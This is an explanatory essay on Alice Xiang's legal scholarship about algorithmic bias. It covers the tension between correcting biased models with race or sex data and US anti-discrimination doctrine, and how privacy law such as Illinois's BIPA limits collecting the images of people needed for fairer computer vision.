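# Alice Xiang's legal scholarship on algorithmic bias, anti-discrimination law and privacy

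## Why correcting a biased algorithm requires demographic data

Alice Xiang, a lawyer and statistician, argues that engineers often need personal data to make an algorithm fairer, but that the law discourages them from using or collecting it. She makes most of this argument in two law review articles. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), she argues that correcting a biased algorithm usually requires data on race or sex, while US anti-discrimination law strongly favors decisions made without such data. *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (2022) covers privacy law, which can keep developers from gathering the varied images of people needed to make computer vision fairer. These conflicts are separate, so a ruling that let a bank use race data to correct a lending model would not help a developer who cannot lawfully collect photographs of faces.

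Sony AI's staff profile, *Alice Xiang*, lists a law degree from Yale, master's degrees in statistics from Harvard and development economics from Oxford, and past work as counsel to technology companies and as a machine-learning practitioner. Xiang led research on fairness, transparency and accountability at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, before announcing her move to Sony in Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021). As of 2026, she is Sony's Global Head of AI Governance and a vice president, and directs a research lab there. Sony has a financial interest in computer vision. According to Knoll (2026), in *Sony Extends its Leading Position as China Overtakes South Korea*, the market research firm Yole Group credits Sony with about half of the world's 2025 revenue from CMOS image sensors, the chips that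 capture pictures in phones and cameras. Other firms lead in security cameras, but Sony also sells to that market. In March 2026, Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2026) announced a security-camera sensor that it advertised as improving recognition accuracy. This interest is relevant mainly to the privacy article, because a camera company gains when developers can collect more images of people. It is much less relevant to race and sex data in hiring or lending, a subject Xiang was already writing about at the Partnership on AI.

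### What US law counts as discrimination

Xiang uses "algorithm" to mean a statistical model trained on data, such as one that ranks job applicants. She calls an algorithm biased when it systematically performs worse for some groups or penalises them. A protected class variable records a legally protected characteristic, such as a person's race, sex or age.

Most discrimination claims against private companies fall under two doctrines. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact requires no intent and covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without sufficient justification. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff first shows that outcomes differ across groups. The defendant may then show that the practice is a business necessity, as a fire department might for a lifting test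 that more women than men fail. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) object that machine-learning researchers equate disparate treatment with any use of a protected class variable, and disparate impact with any gap in outcomes. These definitions leave out the intent required for disparate treatment and the last two steps of the disparate impact test, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. If using a race variable were enough to prove disparate treatment, nearly every method of correcting bias would be illegal. Xiang and Raji consider that reading of the law highly contestable, because an algorithm cannot have intentions.

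These doctrines reflect an old disagreement about what anti-discrimination law is for. Supporters of the anti-classification view think the law should forbid sorting people by protected characteristics for any purpose, while supporters of the anti-subordination view think it should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking group membership into account. The Supreme Court has moved towards anti-classification, which protects majority and minority groups alike, and white men have brought many of the landmark cases. An engineer who adjusts a model to help Black applicants therefore has to consider that applicants of other races might sue.

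### Why deleting the data does not work

Measuring how a model treats different groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. This is one objection to "fairness through unawareness", the intuitive remedy of removing protected class variables from the data. Xiang describes an Optum healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients the same risk scores as healthier white patients. It predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for health, but less money goes to Black patients than to white patients with the same level of need. The researchers who found this in 2019 had to compare patients by race.

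Deleting a protected class variable also leaves behind its proxies, which are correlated variables that can stand in for it, as zip codes do for race in much of the United States. Amazon abandoned a résumé filter after finding that it marked down graduates of women's colleges and applicants who listed a "women's chess club", although nobody had instructed it to consider sex. The company had trained it on past résumés and hiring results, in which women had succeeded less often.

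Even if a developer also removes the close proxies, enough weak ones can together identify a person's group. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two groups are equally large and that each of 25 yes-or-no facts about a person indicates the right group 60% of the time. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, a majority vote among them identifies the group correctly about 85% of the time, or about 98% with 101 facts. Real variables overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but commercial models can use hundreds of them.

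What a model does with the remaining variables is a matter of omitted-variable bias. Take a linear model in which an outcome y depends on an included variable x and an omitted variable z:

y = b0 + b1x + b2z + error

If the developer leaves z out, the coefficient that the model learns for x is no longer b1. Its expected value is

b1 + b2 × d

where d is the slope of the omitted variable on the included one, that is, how much z changes on average when x goes up by one unit. The distortion disappears only if z has no effect on the outcome (b2 = 0) or no linear association with x (d = 0). More complicated models lack so neat a formula, but they too can shift the influence of a missing variable onto its correlates.

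Xiang illustrates the problem with an algorithm that predicts mortality to help doctors or insurers choose between treatment and hospice care. In her hypothetical data, women die at a much lower rate than men and weigh less on average, and the algorithm has each patient's body weight but not their sex. Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra kilogram adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of death, being male adds 4 points, and the proportion of men rises by 0.02 with each extra kilogram. The model then learns a coefficient of 0.05 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.13 for weight, more than two and a half times the true effect. If half the patients are men and the average patient weighs 75 kg, the predicted risk for a woman of 95 kg is 3.6 points too high, because it in effect includes nine-tenths of the added risk of being male. The predicted risk for a man of 55 kg is 3.6 points too low. Anyone inspecting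 the model would also overestimate the effect of body weight on mortality, and would have little reason to suspect an error, since weight plausibly does affect mortality.

Adding sex back to the model corrects the coefficient, but a man and a woman of the same weight then receive different scores, which a strict anti-classification rule forbids.

Some engineers have tried a compromise in which they use the protected class variable to train the model but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Xiang considers these methods less effective because they still rely on proxies, and imperfect proxies can harm some members of the group they are supposed to help. For example, a correction for racial bias that relies on zip code may improve results for minority residents of mostly minority areas but worsen them for minority residents of mostly white areas.

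### The red-car example

Protected class variables can also change what other data mean. Xiang imagines a car insurer whose records show that drivers of red cars have more accidents, because flashy cars attract reckless people. She supposes that some Asian drivers choose red because it is a lucky colour, so a red car is weaker evidence that they are reckless. She says the example is illustrative and may have no empirical basis.

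The numbers here are invented too. Say that red-car drivers have an accident rate of 10% if they are not Asian and 4% if they are, and that the two groups make up 80% and 20% of such drivers. A model blind to race assigns all of them the average:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 8.8%

Asian drivers of red cars then pay for more than twice their actual risk, while other drivers of red cars pay for slightly less than theirs. An interaction variable, which lets the model treat "red car" differently for each group, corrects both errors. Knowing how recklessly each person drives, or why they bought the car, would help the insurer even more, but Xiang points out that customers would have an incentive to lie.

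Xiang's example suits her purpose, perhaps too well. If the two accident rates were swapped, the blind model would assign everyone 5.2%, and adding race would raise the minority drivers' figure to 10%. The prediction would again be more accurate, but few people would call the result fairer. The hypothetical therefore proves that a protected class variable can improve fairness and accuracy together, but not how often it does. Xiang suitably limits her claim, saying that the benefit depends on how developers use the variable. She also cites evidence from real data, including a 2018 study of US college students by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In that study, adding race improved predictions of admitted students' grades and could also raise the share of Black students admitted.

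Elsewhere in the article Xiang writes that fairness generally trades off against accuracy. The two statements are compatible because they concern different operations. Supplying a missing variable gives the model information it lacked, while forcing its outputs towards equality usually lowers its measured accuracy, because the test data contain the same historical bias as the training data. Both operations require data on who belongs to which group.

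### A housing rule that favoured blindness

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule that would have made fairness through unawareness a legal defence. A landlord or lender could have defeated a disparate impact claim over a model by showing that the model's inputs did not materially rely on "substitutes or close proxies for protected classes" and that it predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. The rule would have been the first US regulation to define algorithmic discrimination.

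Xiang found the safe harbour badly drafted even on its own terms. HUD did not say how strong a correlation made a proxy "close", and it set no minimum accuracy, so almost any model could pass the test of being predictive. A model built from dozens of weak proxies would have qualified, and a deliberately discriminatory one might have too. Very different models can perform equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, so a developer could replace a model that openly uses race with one that reaches the same biased results without appearing to use it. Xiang and Raji add that HUD was trying to implement a 2015 Supreme Court decision that required plaintiffs to show a causal connection between a policy and a disparity. Whether a variable appears in a model does not show whether it has a causal connection to the outcome.

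HUD dropped the safe harbour from its final rule in September 2020, saying it was "premature at this time to more directly address algorithms". In *Crucial Yet Overlooked*, her plain-language summary of the article for the Partnership on AI, Xiang attributes the change to public comments, including one from the Partnership itself. Because the proposal never took effect, it is only modest evidence of what the law requires, but it does show that regulators found blindness to protected attributes a natural test of fairness. Lending law supports her point more firmly. Xiang notes that federal rules already bar creditors from considering protected attributes in any aspect of a credit transaction.

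### What practitioners said about getting the data

Xiang also helped to investigate whether any of this affects daily work. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020), she and three co-authors interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations in video calls of 60 to 75 minutes. All the interviewees worked on detecting bias or knew their company's policies or the regulations on demographic data. Thirty-four came from for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. The researchers asked them to describe successful and unsuccessful attempts to use demographic data to check for bias.

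Almost every practitioner described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had age and gender. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had access to data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a product manager in social media.

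Privacy rules were a large part of the explanation, even for Americans. Legal teams based their approach on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives extra protection to data on race, as a "special category", but not to data on age or gender. Few interviewees thought the regulation banned collection outright, but their companies preferred to avoid the risk and often turned down bias checks that needed new data.

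US anti-discrimination law requires mortgage lenders to collect demographic data but almost entirely bars providers of other credit from doing so. To check for discrimination anyway, some institutions estimate race from surnames and addresses. Their compliance teams test models against these estimates and send back the ones that fail, but the engineers who built the models never see the data. People in less regulated industries worried that finding a disparity without a plan to fix it would give future plaintiffs evidence against them.

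Other obstacles had little to do with law. Andrus and colleagues heard that some managers wanted fairness work to improve business metrics, that a distrusted company might get bad publicity if it asked users for their race, and that hardly anyone answered some surveys. Official categories fitted people poorly, but finer ones produced groups too small to analyse. Five attributes with four options each already make 1,024 combinations. Some teams also did not know what they would be allowed to change if they found bias.

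In one healthcare case, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection, so the remedy lay outside the algorithm. They would have missed this if they had removed the language field for the sake of neutrality.

The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews cannot establish how common each obstacle is across the industry. Xiang's article centres on the danger that a court will treat correcting bias as discrimination. Andrus and colleagues report, however, that participants rarely raised that kind of risk. They feared being sued over the bias they might uncover, and a clear legal right to correct an algorithm would not remove that fear or persuade users to hand over their data. The researchers do not recommend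 that companies simply collect more data. They want organisations to decide first what their fairness work is meant to achieve, and to give the people whose data they use a say in how they use it.

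## US anti-discrimination law and the causal test Xiang proposes

Whether an organisation may use race or sex data to correct an algorithm depends partly on whether it is public or private. Public bodies must obey the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. When they classify people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling interest and a policy narrowly tailored to it. The test for sex is somewhat less strict. Private companies are instead subject to statutes such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. When Xiang wrote in 2021, no court had ruled on an attempt to correct a biased algorithm, so she reasoned from cases about students and firefighters.

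### Why the admissions cases suit algorithms badly

In 2003 the Supreme Court decided two challenges to the University of Michigan's admissions policies. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* it struck down an undergraduate system that scored applicants out of 150, required 100 points for admission and gave every applicant from an underrepresented minority 20 points. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* it upheld the law school's policy, under which admissions officers weighed race as one factor among many without assigning it points. The law school wanted a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that they would not feel isolated or like spokespersons for their race.

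Xiang argues that this distinction does not hold in software. An admissions officer can take race into account without saying how much it counted, but a model that uses race has to give it some mathematical effect on scores, just as Michigan did with its 20 points. Multiplying scores instead of adding to them, or building a separate model for each race, would not make the assessment any more individual. Justice David Souter made much the same point in his *Gratz* dissent, writing that the college was merely doing with numbers what the law school did by "holistic review".

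Xiang suggests that the two rulings may be reconciled if the justices objected to how visible race was. Texas, for example, guarantees places at its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class. Legislators adopted the plan to preserve diversity after a court barred the use of race in admissions, yet nobody had successfully challenged it. This reasoning would favour software developers who hide their use of race over those who disclose it. Xiang considers that a bad result at a time when the public wants algorithms open to audit.

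Demographic parity equalises outcomes by requiring a model to select the same proportion of each group. This raises a further problem because it largely fixes the racial composition of the result in advance. That resembles the policy in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), where the Court struck down a medical school's reservation of 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants.

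Some engineers equalise error rates instead. Xiang thinks that this is less like a quota but that courts might still call it racial balancing, because the differences in error rates partly reflect underlying differences between the groups in the data. In an invented example, a tool labels defendants high-risk or low-risk, and police later rearrest 60% of those labelled high-risk and 10% of those labelled low-risk in each of two groups, so the labels mean the same thing for everyone. If the overall rearrest rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other, the tool must label 80% of the first group high-risk but only 20% of the second. It then wrongly labels as high-risk 64% of the people in the first group who are never rearrested, compared with 10% in the second. Researchers have proved that when groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect tool can keep its scores equally meaningful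 for both groups and also equalise both false positive and false negative rates.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) propose that public bodies rely instead on government contracting cases. In those cases, courts have allowed explicit numerical preferences where a government has strong evidence that it played a part in discrimination. The correction must match that evidence, so an agency could often do nothing about bias it had merely inherited from society.

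### The firefighters' exam

A private employer has a different worry, that removing a disparate impact might itself be disparate treatment. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used a written exam and interviews to choose firefighters for promotion. Only white and Hispanic candidates would have been promoted, so the city, fearing a disparate impact suit, threw out the results. Firefighters who would have won promotion sued. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment, because it had no "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would have been liable for disparate impact. Some writers on algorithms concluded from the case that a developer who finds a disparity in a finished model is not allowed to fix it.

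Xiang reads the case more narrowly. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for a test that the city had said it would use. People rarely make that kind of investment in an algorithm, and companies routinely revise their models after release. The justices also did not object to the city's earlier efforts to design a fair test, which included racially balanced panels of assessors. Xiang also draws on the legal scholar Richard Primus's reading that the justices distrusted local politicians who had electoral reasons to favour one group, a concern that applies less to a private company.

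She treats all of this as uncertain, and calls it "very ambiguous" how the Court would view a company that corrected an algorithm before anyone had sued.

### Removing or adding a causal effect

Statutes define discrimination as a decision made "because of" race or sex, and the 2015 housing decision behind HUD's proposed rule also required a causal connection. Xiang therefore proposes judging an algorithm's use of a protected class variable by whether it removes or adds an effect of group membership on the decision, rather than by whether the variable appears at all. A correction that removes such an effect is arguably neutral, even though the developer needed the variable to make it.

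Applying the test requires estimating a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe this directly. For example, someone who takes an aspirin and recovers from a headache cannot know whether it would have gone away anyway. Researchers instead estimate counterfactuals by randomly assigning people to treatments or, when they cannot run experiments, by building models that depend on assumptions.

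In Xiang's example, a company wants an algorithm to help it decide whom to promote. Its records show that managers promoted women much less often than men with similar reviews, qualifications and experience, and a model trained on those records would reproduce the pattern. Xiang gives no figures, but suppose that managers promoted 50 of the company's 200 women, or 25%, and 40% of men with comparable records. The developer models how managers decided about men, then applies that model to the women's records, which yields 80 promotions. The company then trains its algorithm on this corrected history.

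The corrected rate can differ from the rate for all men. Suppose half of the women had strong reviews, compared with three-quarters of the company's 400 men, and managers promoted 60% of the men with strong reviews and 20% of the rest. That makes 200 men promoted, or 50%. Applying the same rates to the women gives 60 promotions among those with strong reviews and 20 among the rest, for the total of 80 above. Demographic parity would require 100. Xiang's method therefore closes 15 points of the 25-point gap and leaves the 10 points that reflect differences in reviews, so it does not operate as a quota.

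The correction also deals with omitted-variable bias. In the corrected history, sex has no effect on promotion among people with the same record. The company can then leave sex out of the finished model without distorting the other weights, if the model of the men's promotions is accurate.

Xiang's promotion example is in some tension with her criticism of other methods. She warns that using protected class variables in training and withholding them afterwards may not satisfy a court, because a judge who finds such variables suspicious in a finished model might find them equally suspicious in its training data. Her example uses sex in this way, so its legal safety depends on judges accepting that the purpose and effect of the correction matter more than the presence of the variable.

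### Perceived sex and actual sex

A counterfactual also needs a point at which events diverge. Asking whether a company would have hired a woman if it had perceived her to be a man changes only the company's belief. Asking whether it would have hired her if she had been born male changes much of her life, perhaps including her degree and work experience, and some people would say that this man would be a different person. The first question isolates the company's own bias, while the second also includes the bias of everyone who influenced her life before she applied. The first question suits the law because courts generally hold organisations responsible for their own discrimination and not for society's.

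Researchers can sometimes test the question about perception directly. Xiang cites a study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under names that suggested different races.

Xiang distinguishes her proposal from work on "counterfactual fairness", in which a developer draws a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In one version, the developer decides which routes from race or sex to the outcome are unfair and removes their effect. For example, a route from race through test scores to university admission might be acceptable if the scores measure ability accurately, but not if they understate the ability of minority students. Xiang expects judges to be sceptical of engineers making this choice, because how much causal influence amounts to illegal discrimination is a legal question. The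 diagrams are also open to dispute, since a developer may have no data on an important cause.

The contrast is less sharp than Xiang suggests. In the promotion example, changing the perception of a woman's sex just before the promotion decision leaves her reviews unchanged. Changing it before her managers wrote the reviews would also correct any bias in them, and might justify more than 80 promotions. Choosing when to change the perception therefore settles much the same question as choosing the arrows in a causal diagram. Xiang's approach does have the advantage of making developers state their choice. If a jurisdiction believed that excessive policing had distorted its arrest data, it would have to estimate what arrest rates would have been without that policing, and a court could examine the estimate.

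### Does race-aware design need a special defence?

Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, objects that Ho and Xiang, by defending race-aware algorithms as affirmative action, concede that such algorithms discriminate against white people and need a special justification. Kim would first ask whether a technique discriminates at all. US courts object to using racial classifications to decide how to treat individuals, but they often accept policies that officials or employers designed with race in mind. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, for instance, a federal appeals court found no discrimination against a man who lost a promotion after his employer advertised nationally to attract a more diverse pool of applicants.

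On this view, a developer may legally collect more data on an underrepresented group, discard supervisors' ratings that undervalue Black employees, or design a healthcare algorithm like Optum's to predict patients' illnesses instead of their costs. Kim thinks that setting different cut-off scores by race to reach fixed proportions is probably illegal. She considers the law unclear on some models that use race to score individuals, but sees strong arguments for allowing them when race only changes what the model infers from other facts.

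Kim also disagrees about the relevant counterfactual. She argues that a rejected white applicant's result should be compared with the result from the model the designers would have built had they not considered race. Rerunning the existing model with only the race variable changed would test the model, she says, but the law concerns the people who designed it. No single model is the one they would have built, because even removing one person from the training data can change someone else's result. The applicant may therefore be unable to prove that race-aware design caused the rejection.

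This argument is persuasive for a model built from scratch, but less so when a company corrects a model already in use, because a plaintiff could ask what score the old version would have given. Kim would answer that nobody is entitled to go on benefiting from a biased model. Like Xiang, she reads *Ricci* as protecting people who had relied on a particular test. Her criticism applies mainly to the 2020 essay on public bodies. In the 2021 article, Xiang herself doubts that using a protected class variable to reduce bias amounts to disparate treatment. Kim and Xiang would probably both permit the promotion correction, but Kim would not require the company to prove a causal effect first.

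### Does reducing bias cost accuracy?

Xiang expects plaintiffs in disparate impact cases to struggle to identify a less discriminatory alternative. She reasons that developers have already optimised the algorithm for accuracy, so a plaintiff would need a fundamentally better technique or less biased data.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, reject the general assumption behind this argument. They say that the Rashomon effect, in which different models are equally accurate at the same task, is almost universal. Some of these models will have less disparate impact than the one a company happened to choose, they say, because models can distribute the same number of errors differently.

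A hypothetical lender has 50 male and 50 female applicants, and 25 in each group would repay. One model wrongly approves ten men and wrongly rejects ten women. Another wrongly approves five people and wrongly rejects five in each group. Both are 80% accurate and make the same number of each type of mistake, but the first approves 70% of the men and 30% of the women, while the second approves half of each group.

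Xiang knew of the effect, but in 2021 she used it mainly to explain how a company could conceal bias. Her essay with Ho had come closer to Black and colleagues' point. The essay includes a chart of hypothetical models, many of which a developer could make fairer without losing any accuracy. A developer has to trade accuracy for fairness only after reaching the best available combinations of the two, which ordinary development may never do.

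The size of the improvement is uncertain. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, acknowledge that a model with few errors has few to redistribute, that developers cannot know in advance which changes will help most, and that searching costs money. They also report one practical success, in which an independent monitor of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, found models that reduced disparities and performed comparably to the original.

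They conclude that the law should require companies to search for such models, since plaintiffs rarely have the data or computing power to do so. Their conclusion weakens the case for Xiang's pessimism about disparate impact claims but supports her main argument, because the search requires demographic data.

### Can sex be separated from everything else?

Xiang's article cites an earlier, more philosophical objection in a footnote. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny that sex is a self-contained trait that causes other things. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A standard causal diagram shows sex influencing admission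 both directly and through choice of department, so an analyst can remove one influence and keep the other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex cannot be separated from the social expectations attached to it. They compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than an effect of it, so it makes little sense to ask what Catholicism would cause if the Pope had nothing to do with it. Similarly, they argue, the social expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in American society, so an analyst who holds such expectations constant has changed the category under study.

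Xiang's emphasis on perception partly answers this criticism. A researcher can change the name on a résumé without deciding what sex or race ultimately is, and if employers then respond differently, they have treated similar applications differently. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of such experiments. A name conveys many social meanings, so changing it does not isolate sex or race. This hardly matters for showing that an employer treated people unequally, but it matters more when the company in the promotion example decides which men are "comparable". A career break or a reputation for assertiveness may mean something different in a woman's record than in a man's, and no statistical method can settle whether that difference is fair.

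### Changes in the law since 2021

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The distinction between *Gratz* and *Grutter* has therefore lost most of its practical importance, since a university can no longer protect a racial preference by leaving it unquantified. Chief Justice John Roberts criticised the universities' goals as too vague for courts to measure, although earlier decisions had treated precise racial targets as quotas, a conflict Xiang had identified two years earlier.

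After the ruling, Roberts's list of interests that could still justify using race included remedying specific, identified instances of illegal past discrimination, so Ho and Xiang's contracting route remains possible in principle. Its main weakness also remains, because if an algorithm mirrors society at large, an agency will seldom be able to trace the bias to its own conduct. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall*, Xiang's 2024 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, describes AI as a mirror of society's just and unjust patterns, though it is mostly about why it is unhelpful to ask whether people or machines are fairer, not about her causal test.

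Kim's distinction between classifying individuals and designing policies with race in mind has fared better so far. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a race-neutral admissions policy that officials had adopted at a selective Virginia high school, partly to increase diversity. The refusal set no national precedent, but it left in place an appeals court decision in the school's favour. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), however, the Court made some suits against employers easier by holding that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII.

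Federal policy on disparate impact reversed in 2025. By late 2024, a range of federal and state regulators had told companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives when developing algorithms, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024). In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instructing federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds.

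An executive order cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue under it. Since January 2026, Illinois has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, even if the effect is unintended. An Illinois employer that ignores bias in its hiring model therefore risks a claim under state law, but if it uses race data to correct the bias, it may have to defend itself against a federal claim of disparate treatment.

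## How privacy law limits the images needed for fairer computer vision

Xiang's 2022 article covers what she calls human-centric computer vision, meaning systems that developers train or test on images of people. Examples include facial recognition and systems that focus a camera on a face or help a self-driving car detect pedestrians.

Xiang calls a person "seen" when a developer has collected and processed images of their face or body to build a computer vision system. A person is "mis-seen" when a finished system fails to detect them, confuses them with someone else or mischaracterises them, for example by flagging an honest customer as a shoplifter. She argues that people want to be neither seen nor mis-seen, but that a system may work badly for people whose group is missing from its training images.

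Xiang counts people as "seen" only when a developer uses images of them to build or improve a model. A customer filmed by a shop camera is under surveillance, but is not seen in this sense unless a developer later uses the footage for that purpose. Xiang limits her argument to development because images that a system captures in use seldom help to make it fairer, so protecting them usually does not reduce fairness. Even in development, she says only that privacy and bias correction "can sometimes conflict".

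The conflict affects groups more than individuals. One person who withholds a photo barely changes a model trained on a million images, but if most members of a small minority withhold theirs, the model may work badly for the whole group, including members who agreed to take part.

### Why images differ from tables of data

A bank can greatly reduce the privacy risk in a table of loans by removing names and other identifying details. But a face can identify someone without a name attached, and blurring it may remove what the model needs to learn. Some image recognition tasks also take millions of images, whereas a simple model can learn from a few thousand rows of a table. Apple said it used more than a billion images to train Face ID, which unlocks iPhones.

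Collecting more data is also more useful in computer vision, where Xiang traces most bias to two causes. One is that some groups are missing from the training data. For example, facial recognition algorithms developed in Western countries work better on white faces, while those from East Asia work better on East Asian faces. The other is spurious correlations, which are misleading patterns in the data. Researchers found that gender classifiers were more likely to mistake men for women indoors and women for men outdoors. A model can learn this error from photos that show women mostly indoors and men mostly outdoors, and a more balanced set of photos can correct it.

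Black people in the United States have faced higher arrest rates for drug crimes despite similar rates of offending. Adding more of their arrest records would only reinforce this pattern, so a developer has to estimate the bias and counteract it. This kind of correction raises the legal problems in Xiang's 2021 article. Adding varied photographs, by contrast, looks much less like affirmative action because it requires no quotas or separate thresholds and usually makes a recognition system more accurate.

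Xiang attributes bias to the design of a model as well as to its data. She cites a 2018 study of gender classifiers which found that skin tone did not explain their unequal accuracy. A developer who collected more photos of dark-skinned people might therefore miss the real cause.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a dataset of about 100 million photographs that users had uploaded. IBM researchers used a million of them to build Diversity in Faces, which they released in January 2019 to help others measure the diversity of their own datasets. The photos had Creative Commons licences, which dealt with copyright, but the people shown had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. A photographer who grants a licence may not know the people in the photo. Tim Janecyk, who later sued, had for example photographed strangers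 on the streets of Chicago.

IBM's researchers had no data on the subjects' race, so they instead measured features such as skin colour, facial symmetry and the proportions of the face and skull. Xiang objects that race is a social category, which such measurements do not capture. She also objects that the method could be misused in the way that the pseudoscience of physiognomy used physical differences between races.

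For FairFace, another dataset meant to be diverse, the creators paid online workers to guess people's demographic characteristics from their photos. They treated an answer as correct if at least two workers agreed on it, and discarded the image if none agreed. Xiang warns that discarding these images could remove people who do not fit the categories neatly, including multiracial, non-binary and transgender people. Both projects avoided asking people about their race, but only by creating sensitive data about them without their involvement.

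After journalists drew attention to the source of IBM's photos, Janecyk and another Illinois resident, Steven Vance, brought proposed class actions in 2020 against companies including IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric identifiers. Xiang says the controversy was one reason IBM ended its facial recognition programme.

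Microsoft won in October 2022. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's order in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), two people connected with the company had downloaded the dataset. A contractor in Washington state rejected it because the pictures did not look like passport photos. An intern in New York looked at it for about half an hour and rejected it because she needed several pictures of each person. BIPA does not apply to conduct outside Illinois, and the judge found that Microsoft's connection to the state was trivial at most. He also found no evidence that Microsoft had benefited from the plaintiffs' biometric data.

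Amazon won on the same day. Xiang writes in her article that Microsoft, Amazon and Google used the dataset to make their models fairer, but according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022), Microsoft and Amazon evaluated the dataset and neither chose to use it.

The plaintiffs agreed to drop their claims against IBM in May 2023 (MLex, *Plaintiffs in US IBM facial-recognition privacy case agree to drop claims*, 2023). The Google case lasted longest. A judge dismissed it in March 2024 but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. That December, she allowed them to proceed with claims that Google had collected their data without consent and unjustly enriched itself (Bloomberg Law, *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database*, 2024). Google settled in October 2025 on unspecified terms (MLex, *Google reaches settlement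 in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set*, 2025).

The lawsuits only partly support Xiang's argument. None of the four produced a final ruling on whether BIPA forbids a company to use such photos to reduce bias, and the contractor and the intern in the Microsoft case had rejected the dataset for practical reasons. But Microsoft spent more than two years defending itself over two brief downloads, and Google spent more than five years in court. A cautious legal department would probably tell its engineers to avoid similar datasets.

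### Why consent is hard to obtain at scale

Getting permission from everyone pictured can be difficult, even for social media companies, which are best placed to ask because their users upload photos for free. Users also post pictures of friends and strangers, and the company may be unable to tell whether those people have consented without first trying to recognise them.

Other developers often have to buy images. Xiang cites a labelling service that charges $6 an image and says that vendors have quoted her as much as $40. At those prices, a million images would cost between $6 million and $40 million, and a billion at least $6 billion. Many developers need far fewer because they adapt an existing model, though someone had to collect images to train that model too. Xiang points out that these costs favour the few companies with huge photo platforms.

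Paid photos also tend to look staged. Vendors ask for a set of pictures, such as one indoors, one outdoors and one of the person holding an object, and these lack the crowds, blur and odd lighting of everyday life. Vendors often recruit in only one country because consent forms have to follow local law. This can make a model less reliable elsewhere. Object recognition models trained mostly on US images, for example, have performed poorly at recognising soap and cooking equipment in developing countries.

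Balancing the images is another problem. In Xiang's example, three gender categories, three age groups, five ancestry groups, five types of scene, three camera angles and two lighting conditions make 1,350 combinations. With 100 images of each, a developer would need 135,000 images, which would cost $5.4 million at the highest price she was quoted. A large company could afford that for a test set, but 135,000 images would be too few to train some recognition models from scratch. Finding enough people from a small group, such as Native Americans, would require targeted recruitment, which can become exploitative.

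Developers go without consent for reasons other than cost. Xiang cites a survey by the journal *Nature* in which more than half of respondents thought researchers did not need informed consent to use images of people's faces. She says that large consent-based datasets are possible, and Sony has since built one.

### What BIPA and the GDPR require

Under BIPA, a private company must tell people that it is collecting or storing their biometric identifiers and for how long, and get their written release. These identifiers include a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not photographs, so the duty usually begins when software extracts measurements from a photo. According to Yew and Xiang's *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022), courts have applied the phrase both to facial landmarks, which mark points on a face, and to the templates used to match faces. Developers also use landmarks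 in tools that don't identify anyone, so the law can affect much more than facial recognition.

BIPA has limits, however. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a BIPA claim over software that compares digital fingerprints of whole images. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) explains that the software did not perform facial recognition and that its output could not be used to re-identify the plaintiff.

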